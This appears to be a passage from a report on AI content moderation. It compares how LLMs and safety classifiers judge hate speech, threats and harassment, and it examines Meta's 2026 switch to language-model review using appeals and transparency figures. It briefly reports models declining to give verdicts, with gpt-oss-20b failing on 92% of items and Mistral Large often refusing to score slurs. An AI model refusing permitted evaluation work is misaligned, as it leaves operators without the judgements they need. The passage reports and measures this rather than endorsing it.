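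It takes less work to fetch context only for posts that need it. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the post alone, whether seeing the previous post would change annotators' votes, and it reached an ROC AUC of 0.80. Human reviewers could use the same filter, since reading long threads is slow. Schouten and colleagues cut their threads into short pieces because they thought it impractical for annotators to read dozens of comments for each label.

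This filter would not find pile-ons. It looks for posts whose meaning depends on the previous post, and a mildly mocking comment in a pile-on may mean the same with or without it. The target experiences all the comments together, though they may be spread over many threads and accounts. A platform could detect a sudden rise in messages from strangers to one person without interpreting any of them, but a joke that goes viral produces the same rise. To tell the two apart, someone still has to read the messages or ask the recipient.

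## One text, several AI moderators: how far their verdicts differ

Two platforms with identical rules can treat the same post differently if they use different AI moderators. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) compares several moderators on texts that people had labelled. One was the remark "I just saw a woman masterfully parallel park thats a first for me", which annotators had marked as sexist. OpenAI's moderation service flagged it, but Llama Guard and Google's similar classifier, ShieldGemma, did not.

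### Seven systems and a million sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on hate speech. Two were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, which score text against fixed categories. Four were general language models that now have successors: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective.

The researchers built nearly a million hostile sentences from interchangeable parts. Each sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and makes one of about 55 hostile claims, for example that the group is ruining the country. Most then add one of 70 endings, which range from a vague demand for action to a call for violence. The groups include races, religions, occupations, political camps and activists, and some of the names are slurs. The researchers used similar templates to produce about 320,000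 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones.

The language models received a short instruction to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and state whether it needed flagging. The instruction did not define hate speech. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | All hostile sentences | Those about "woke people" | Flags a text when the score exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
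| Mistral Large | 0.80 | 0.74 | varies by group |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.65 | varies by group |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.54 | varies by group |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.46 | varies by group |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.51 | gives no verdict |

The seven systems' highest and lowest scores for "woke people" were 0.53 apart, compared with 0.38 for Christians and 0.37 for Asians. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the systems was above 0.2. The systems agreed most closely on sentences that contained the most severe slurs. Scores varied most for groups defined by education, interests or social class, which hate speech policies often don't protect.

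Some of this variation is legitimate. The hostile set includes sentences such as "Some college students don't work hard enough", which few policies would forbid, so a low score there may be correct. The scores also measure different things, since Perspective rates toxicity rather than hate speech. OpenAI's service flags a sentence that scores 0.5, but Mistral's does not. Fasching and Lelkes report scores rather than the share of sentences on which the verdicts conflicted, which could be smaller or larger than the gaps in scores suggest.

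### Slurs in friendly sentences

Five systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. These two seem to react to the group itself. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, whereas OpenAI's scored it at 0.02 to 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's high scores as false positives, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would want those sentences flagged.

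The researchers also tested sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", which they treat as implicit hate speech because the slur insults the group that the sentence praises. Claude gave the sentences with slurs for Black people scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave them 0.02 to 0.14. Averaged over all systems, the most severe of these slurs scored 0.62, and "commies" in the same sentences scored below 0.04. Scores for praise of "alt-right members" ranged from 0.00 (GPT-4o) to 0.96 (Mistral's service).

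The systems could not tell abuse from reclaimed use in this test because they had no information about the speaker. The test also covers only one kind of implicit abuse, leaving out mock praise and coded language, which several models in the YouTube experiment missed.

### What disagreement proves

When two systems apply the same rule to the same text and reach opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A majority of seven systems can also be wrong, because systems trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

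Disagreement does set a minimum for the errors. Suppose two systems have error rates e₁ and e₂, disagree on a share d of texts, and are both wrong on a share b. Each disagreement contains one error and each shared mistake contains two, so

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

If two systems disagree on 20% of texts, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one system is wrong on 10% or more. If each is wrong on 15%, they give the same wrong answer on 5% of all texts, or one in 16 of the texts they agree on.

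Machlovi and colleagues' data contains a likely example of two moderators making the same mistake. One tweet reported that police had fired more tear gas while a crowd shouted "peace and harmony". It came from a dataset about violence at protests and was labelled "unsafe". OpenAI's service and a model the researchers had trained on such labels both flagged it, although most platforms would leave up a report of a protest.

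This reasoning assumes that all the systems apply the same rule. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left hate speech undefined, so each language model applied its own standard, and two models could disagree while both being right by their own standards. Prompt wording did not explain the differences. Across ten different prompts tested on 1,000 sentences, each model stayed consistent with itself, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, while the models continued to disagree with one another.

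### What artificial sentences can show

Templates are well suited to finding unequal treatment. If two sentences differ only in the name of a group and a system scores them differently, the name must have caused the difference. The cause is harder to isolate in real posts, because posts about two groups also differ in topic, tone and author.

Templated sentences can't show how often the systems would disagree on a real platform, because few users write that way and the sentences have no thread, author or sarcasm. The million sentences also recombine the same 55 or so claims, so they are far from a million independent tests.

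Scores on synthetic text can also overstate performance. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard averaged a macro-F1 of 0.92 on GPT HateCheck, a synthetic dataset, but 0.77 and 0.74 on texts that Machlovi and colleagues gathered from ten human-labelled datasets. Some of that drop reflects poor labels. For example, "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" is labelled "unsafe", so a system that does not flag it is marked wrong.

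### Testing one criterion at a time

Giving every system the same written rule should remove the disagreement about standards if the systems follow the rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tests whether they do. Language models have scored well on moderation benchmarks since at least 2024, but the labels in these benchmarks usually combine several criteria, so a model can match them without applying any one criterion correctly.

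Zhang and colleagues separated three criteria:

- **Appearance:** offensive or otherwise sensitive language is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- **Intention:** the author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- **Instructions:** the text gives practical guidance for doing harm.

GPT-4.1 scored each text from four existing datasets on six features, from 0 to 10, without being given the criteria. The features included harsh vocabulary, the author's support for what the text describes, and the author's distance from it. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text meets the intention criterion if its harm and support scores are both above 3 and its support score exceeds its distance score by more than 2.

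The researchers then gave four language models one criterion at a time. The table shows the results of the two strongest on 20,000 news comments from Civil Comments.

| Label to predict | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-5.2 recall | Gemini 2.5 Pro accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's combined label | 76% | 92% | 77% | 92% |
| Appearance | 63% | 94% | 57% | 91% |
| Intention | 91% | 33% | 92% | 25% |
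| Instructions | 98% | 75% | 99% | 50% |

Both models caught over 90% of violations of the combined label but at most a third of those that depended on intention. Their accuracy on intention was high only because few comments meet that criterion. The figures imply that at most about one in nine do, so a program that never flagged anything would be at least 89% accurate. When judging appearance, the models flagged too much, including mild or idiomatic swearing such as "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day".

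Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's answers to two criteria on the same text. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" meets the intention criterion but only asks for instructions and contains none. Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both criteria. On texts where the two criteria require different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right in 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Gemini in 7% to 47%. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always gave the same answer to both would score zero.

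The formula-generated labels are a weak point. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the formulas' labels on 98% for instructions but only 82% for appearance and 84% for intention. Some of the models' supposed mistakes are defensible. One comment opposed admitting more Somali refugees, claiming that Somalis in Canada do badly economically and are often involved in violent crime. The formula labelled it harmful in intention, but the prompt's criterion was whether the author encouraged harmful behaviour, and a careful reader could answer no. The models' true recall on intention may therefore be higher than the table shows.

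### "Threat, unless clearly a joke"

Zhang and colleagues' method applies to rules about joking threats, though they did not test one. Suppose a platform removes threats unless they are clearly jokes. Applying the method means splitting this rule into two questions, whether the text is a threat and whether it is clearly a joke, and answering each separately for every test text.

| Text | Does it announce harm to someone? | Could the author mean it? | Correct action |
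|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending", between friends | Yes | No | Leave up |
| "I'll kill you", from a stranger who has posted the target's address | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| "I'll kill you", in a quarrel between strangers | Yes | Yes, because nothing marks it as a joke | Remove |
| "See you at eight", between friends | No | No | Leave up |

Next, the tester asks the model each question in a separate call. A model that reacts only to violent words will answer yes to both questions for the first three texts and no to both for the last. It gets the first question right for all four texts and the second right for three, which looks good. Finally, the tester looks only at texts where the two answers should differ. Here that is the joke between friends, which the model gets wrong.

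An ordinary benchmark would hide this failure because it contains few jokes of this kind. On a benchmark with 10 serious threats, 2 joking threats and 88 ordinary posts, the same model would remove both joking threats and still have 98% accuracy, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.91.

This rule would require adding to the six features, because none of them measures joking. Zhang and colleagues told the human annotators to treat a joke without clear harmful intent as safe, but the formula can rate a joke safe only if GPT-4.1 gives it a low support score. The test texts would also need their context, since "I'll kill you" appears in three of the four rows.

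### Topics that raise the risk of a false alarm

A common explanation for false alarms is that models react to rude words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, using comments that human annotators had not considered toxic, though a minority may have disagreed. GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained offensive terms, and GPT-4o then judged whether each comment was toxic. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

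| Dataset | False positive rate with offensive terms | False positive rate without them | Share of false alarms without offensive terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |

Offensive terms make a false alarm much more likely. But 95% of the harmless news comments contain none, so even a 6% error rate on those comments produces most of the false alarms. A filter that corrected only for offensive terms would still make these errors.

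To find out what else might contribute to false alarms, Wang and colleagues took short comments that a model had wrongly flagged and asked the model to guess who wrote each one and in what situation. They measured which topics were more prominent in the imagined scene than in the comment, then did the same for comments the model had judged correctly. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories were linked to false alarms much more strongly than race and gender were. The imagined scenes don't show why the model flagged a comment, and the researchers treat them only as clues.

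One test of whether a comment's introduction changes the verdict used 5,000 harmless comments. Each appeared several times with different introductions, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", or a neutral one about "something" and "someone". GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1.0% of the comments with the neutral introduction, 1.4% when the speaker was a Democrat and 2.1% when the speaker was a Republican. GPT-4 Turbo flagged between 0.6% and 0.9% with every introduction.

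The largest increase for any model was 1.2 percentage points, so topic explains few false alarms in this test. It could still matter at the scale of a platform, where GPT-3.5's rates would produce about 21,000 false alarms per million harmless comments for Republicans and 14,000 for Democrats, even with identical wording. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

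### Several violations and changing rules

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Generalized Moderation Policy benchmark, which tests two further difficulties. The first task is to list every violation in a text, such as an insult that is also racist and sexist. Of the 980 violating texts, 81% contain more than one kind of violation. The second task is to judge 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for a news livestream, an esports chat, a shopping site and a coding forum. Anything a set of rules does not forbid is allowed.

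The test covered more than 20 models. On the first task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which pools all violations, but only 0.54 on macro-F1, which weights the 12 categories equally. It did well on common violations such as insults and poorly on rare ones such as drug abuse. This difference matters more if the penalty depends on which rule the user broke than if the platform removes the whole post for any violation.

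On the second task, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules, which ban all insults, and 0.51 under the esports rules, which allow most of them. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model reacted to offensive words instead of the rules. That is plausible, but part of the drop is probably due to the base rate, since precision falls when fewer texts break the rules. The published counts indicate that at least 30% of the texts break the shopping rules and at most about 25% break the esports rules.

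The benchmark also favours three of the models it tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, because their votes set its labels. Human experts chose the label only when all three disagreed. The texts are partly artificial, because Grok-3 merged simple texts into more complicated ones.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned before answering, its macro-F1 on the first task fell from 0.57 to 0.47, but its average F1 on the second rose from 0.60 to 0.65. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the average F1 of six models on the second task by 0.03.

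Some models often gave no usable verdict. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b failed to answer on 92% of the texts in Dong and colleagues' first task, and they excluded it. Mistral Large often refused to score slurs in Fasching and Lelkes's tests. An operator has to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a flag.

### General models and dedicated safety classifiers

*Safety-Flag* measures false alarms, misses and calibration for four specialised classifiers and six general models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. All ten judged the same items, about half of them harmful. The items are mostly chatbot requests and test statements, not social media posts.

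| System | False positive rate | Share of harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis look best, but their training data overlapped with some of the test sets. The general models vary widely around their average. On the full test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo 2 missed 54% of harmful ones. The commercial models GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini each flagged less than 10% of harmless items but missed 25% and 19% of harmful ones, respectively.

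Small changes to the prompt can reverse the main type of error a model makes. On a set of moral judgements, OLMo 2 wrongly flagged 3% of harmless items and missed 80% of harmful ones. After the researcher swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it wrongly flagged 73% and missed 2%. Such swaps reversed the main type of error in 4 of 12 tests, all with OLMo 2 or Gemma 2.

### Whether confidence identifies the doubtful cases

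A platform that can't trust every verdict might send only doubtful cases to people, but it would need to know how likely each verdict is to be wrong. Confidence here is the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer. A model is calibrated if, for example, its verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. The general models in *Safety-Flag* were 94% confident on average but right only 74% of the time.

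Temperature scaling is a simple correction that converts the confidence p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides them by a number T, and converts the result back into a probability. T is chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. For Gemma 2, T was about 6.2, which turns a confidence of 99% into 68%. The correction reduced Gemma's calibration error from 0.169 to 0.037, and the errors of all six general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

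Temperature scaling can't change a verdict, because a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. It also keeps the texts in the same order of confidence, so a reviewer who takes the least confident cases first receives the same cases. This routing works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The table shows the error rate on the remaining texts after people take over the least confident ones.

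| Model | No human review | People review 20% | People review 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Routing helped every model, and the strongest gained the most in relative terms. OLMo 2 had one of the lowest calibration errors before correction, but its confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. An operator should therefore test calibration separately from how well confidence predicts mistakes.

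No large platform could have people read even a fifth of its posts. If harmful posts are rare, most of the cases a model is least confident about will also be harmless. Sending only these cases to human reviewers also misses the model's confident mistakes. If a model is almost certain that "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" is a threat, the post never reaches a reviewer.

A second system could catch some of these cases if the platform sends every disagreement to a person. In the earlier example of two systems that are each wrong on 15% of texts and disagree on 20%, people would review that 20%, and the error rate on the rest would be about 6%. This works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both react to violent words, both would remove the joke, and no person would review it.

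## Meta's move to language-model moderation in 2026

In 2026 Meta replaced much of the human review on Facebook and Instagram with large language models. It reports that the models make fewer mistakes than people do, but it has published little about how it counted mistakes. Different AI moderators can judge the same post differently, so a platform that relies on one needs good evidence of how often it is wrong.

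### What Meta announced in March

Meta wrote in December 2025 that it would move to more advanced models over the next few years. Meta (2026) set out the plan the following March. It promised to use the new systems only where they consistently beat its current methods, and to rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. The rules would stay the same. The AI would take over repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic images, and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would design, test and oversee the systems, and keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans and reports to the police.

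Meta supported the plan with results from early tests. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. Compared with human review teams, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation and had a mistake rate more than 60% lower.

None of these results concerns satire, threats or harassment. A reviewer can often check a scam or an impersonation against outside facts, such as who owns an account or where a link leads, but there is rarely a record of whether an insult is banter between friends. Meta also wrote that the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and can adapt to slang, emoji and regional code words. It gave no test results for how well they adapt.

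### The rollout and the complaints from inside Meta

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, takes these figures from a *Financial Times* report. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same report, dates the first half of the change to 2025.

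Meta trained the models on its reviewers' past decisions, including some from appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta first used Google's Gemini, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Moderators from different companies disagree so much that switching models could change which posts stay up, even though the rules are the same.

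*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises complaints from Meta employees that the *Guardian* published on 25 November. They said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rules. Users then find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Some teams have shrunk to two thirds or half their former size, and one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. In June, an insider had told the *Financial Times* that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too thin for such a fast rollout.

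These accounts are anonymous, and staff mostly hear about the cases that go wrong, so the accounts can't show how common the errors are. Meta also has an interest in the outcome, since the *Financial Times* expects the change to save it billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

Several public incidents this autumn added to the criticism, but they are weak evidence about how language models classify posts. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said a day later that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a misclassified joke or threat.

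Wallace also describes a dispute in Brazil that more directly concerns the meaning of a post. President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned the taunt "Flávio, future prisoner!!", aimed at his opponent, into "Flávio future president!!". A person or model relying on that translation to moderate the post would mistake mockery for support.

### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

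In response, Meta told the *Guardian* that its latest tests showed the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content" and finding 10% more actual violations. It had given the *Financial Times* the same two figures five months earlier, in June, so either the later tests produced identical results or Meta was repeating the old figures.

Meta has not published its human reviewers' error rate, so the absolute size of a 13% reduction in mistakes is unknown. The reduction would lower an error rate of 10% to 8.7%, or one of 2% to 1.74%. The nearest public figure is Facebook's precision of about 91%, meaning about 9% of its removals are wrong, and a 13% cut would lower that to about 7.8%. But this precision covers removals by software as well as by people, so it isn't the baseline Meta used.

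The word "mistakes" is also ambiguous. Suppose reviewers checking a batch of posts catch 1,000 violations, miss 500 and remove 100 posts that broke no rules. The table shows three different results that would fit Meta's claim.

| Reviewer | What counts as a mistake | Violations caught | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| AI | Each innocent post removed | 1,100 | 400 | 87 |
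| AI | The share of removals that are wrong | 1,100 | 400 | 94 |
| AI | Every wrong decision, including misses | 1,100 | 400 | 122 |

In the last row, the AI removes 22% more innocent posts than human moderators did, but it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall because it misses fewer violations. In its March announcement, Meta promised "fewer over-enforcement mistakes", which suggests that the company counts wrongful removals and makes the scenario in the last row less likely. Meta's definition of a mistake would settle this.

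Meta has not disclosed who decided which verdicts were mistakes either. According to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), before fully launching a new AI tool, the company records what the tool would have done and has human reviewers assess the results. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers. If the 13% comes from a similar process, Meta's own staff or contractors decided which verdicts were mistakes.

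That would give the models an advantage, because they learned from earlier decisions by reviewers of the same kind. Such a model tends to give the answer most reviewers would give, which in the earlier example of 100 comments was enough to make 25% fewer mistakes than a person. Some of Meta's 13% could come from the same effect. Predicting the usual verdict is still useful to a platform that wants similar posts treated alike, but it doesn't help someone who writes an unusual joke.

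The average could also combine very different results across categories. If sexual solicitation caused a fifth of all mistakes and the 60% reduction from March applied to it, that category alone would lower total mistakes by 12%, leaving almost no improvement in the others. The models could be worse than people at judging harassment. Meta hasn't published separate results for satire, threats or harassment, so outsiders can't rule this out.

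### What appeals reveal about errors

The best public data on individual categories come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish how much they remove, how users' complaints turn out, and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The table shows Facebook's EU figures for January to June 2025, before most of the change to language models. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

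| Rule broken | Posts removed | Removed by automation | Removals appealed | Appeals that restored the post | Restored posts as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
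| All removals | 23,800,120 | 81% | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

Harassment and violent speech were among the categories Meta automated least, so replacing human reviewers changes more there than in nudity, where software already made nearly all removals. Newer figures probably exist, since the European Commission lists reports from other large platforms for February and August 2026, but a search did not find Facebook's.

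Appeals give only a rough idea of the error rate. If Meta had restored every post it wrongly removed for harassment, 4% of its harassment removals would have been mistakes. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be 17%. If the appeal decisions are right, the true rate is probably between the two, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

The low success rate of harassment appeals is poor evidence that the removals were correct. A second reviewer who sees the same insult without the conversation around it will often repeat the first reviewer's mistake. The median appeal on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide, which leaves little time to find out how two people know each other. Many nudity appeals succeed, perhaps because a second look at a photograph can settle whether it shows nudity.

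Not every restored post was removed by mistake. Meta says, for example, that it may remove a post because of a malicious link and restore it once the link is safe. It restores some posts without an appeal, for instance when one user's successful appeal shows that it wrongly removed many copies. Appeals and restorations can also relate to removals from an earlier period, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

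A separate count covers posts that Meta wrongly left up. People who had reported a post complained 1.94 million times about Meta's decision to keep it, and Meta then removed the post in 190,252 cases, about 10%. This count includes only mistakes that someone reported and then complained about, and many targets of harassment do neither.

Meta also publishes an overturn rate for automated decisions, the share of items its software acted on that Meta later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook alone, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Every language was above the overall rate, probably because the overall rate also covers accounts. On Facebook in the EU, software closed 105 million accounts in those six months but removed only 19 million posts, so the overall rate would be lower if few of those accounts were restored.

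The figures by language only partly support the employees' complaint about languages other than English. The rate for English was 10.7%, well below Italian (23.1%), Spanish (20.6%) and German (18.5%), but above Bulgarian (6.9%) and Romanian (6.0%). A high rate can mean that the software makes more mistakes in a language, or that users appeal more often and reviewers correct more of the mistakes.

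Automating appeals would make reversals even less informative. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's assurance in March that people would continue to play a key role in such appeals. If the same model judges both the post and the appeal, or if the appeal model was trained on the same decisions, the two judgments will tend to agree, so the overturn rate could fall even if the number of errors does not.

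Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, overturned Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three quarters of its decisions up to August 2025, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That share includes cases in which the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not send the content. It also covers only decisions that someone disputed, so it does not show that three quarters of all moderation decisions are wrong.

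### Whether harassment is rising or falling

Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, should show whether the new systems miss more abuse. Meta's report for the first half of 2026 lists two notable changes. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose, which Meta attributes to world events. The report lists no notable change for bullying and harassment, so their prevalence stayed roughly the same. However, Meta's measure leaves out harassment that depends on context, which includes much of what a language model might get wrong.

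Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. Measured bullying on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that AI would help measure prevalence in later reports. If similar models moderate posts and label the samples, a sarcastic insult that both fail to recognise would be missing from both the removals and the prevalence figure.

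Platform-wide averages can also hide abuse aimed at a few people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). It found that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled between the six months before Meta relaxed its moderation in 2025 and the six months after. The study covers the relaxed policies, not the language models that came later, but it illustrates why a lower error count alone is not enough. Social Media Today made the same objection to Meta's earlier claims of fewer mistakes.

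### The arguments for and against automation

Scale is the strongest argument for Meta's plan. Users post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Meta says around 40,000 people work on safety and security, and many of them do not review posts. Even if they all did, and users posted only 100 billion items a quarter, each person would have to check 2.5 million. Software has to review most posts, so the realistic alternative to a language model is often an older trained classifier.

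Automation also spares people from some of the worst material. Meta used to outsource much of this work to poorly paid reviewers in Kenya, as Harrison Dupré notes, and the job exposed them to extremely disturbing content. A model can apply the same interpretation of a rule to millions of posts, whereas two tired reviewers may interpret it differently. Trained people often disagree about toxicity, sarcasm and threats, so human judgement is a modest standard to beat.

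However, consistency also makes mistakes more widespread. A reviewer who misunderstands a kind of joke wrongly removes a few posts, but a model that misclassifies it can remove every such joke on the platform. Software faults spread in the same way. A bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for a very brief period at the end of 2025.

Meta's critics are most convincing about the model's mistakes. If Meta dismisses the reviewers who handle hard cases, it loses the people who could correct the model and whose new decisions could train it as slang and political references change. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace quotes, adds that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

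The evidence for automation is therefore stronger for some tasks than for others. Meta reported large gains on scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, and a fall in the prevalence of nudity. For satire, threats and harassment, it has reported only an average that may not include them.

### The Oversight Board's review

The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board responded within days of the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little data. They warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and that bias, invented facts and fast-moving crises could cause serious harm. They cited no test results for the warning, but it agrees with the experiments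 on sarcasm and satire. It also matters for Meta's satire exception, which protects users only if a moderator recognises the ridicule.

The co-chairs asked Meta to audit the models regularly and to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. They also objected to language models deciding which speech stays online when human rights are not necessarily central to the decision.

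The Board has also started to examine account bans. Meta's March report describes this as the Board's first review of how the company disables accounts. In June 2026, the Board decided a case about an account that Meta had banned partly for threats against a journalist. Misreading a post does more harm when it leads to a ban, because the user loses the whole account and not just the post.

On 1 October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asked the public for evidence on questions including how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how appeals should work, and how outsiders could audit such a system. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so the public can't check what the Board saw. In October it was still gathering evidence, which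 it plans to turn into guidance for all companies that moderate with language models.
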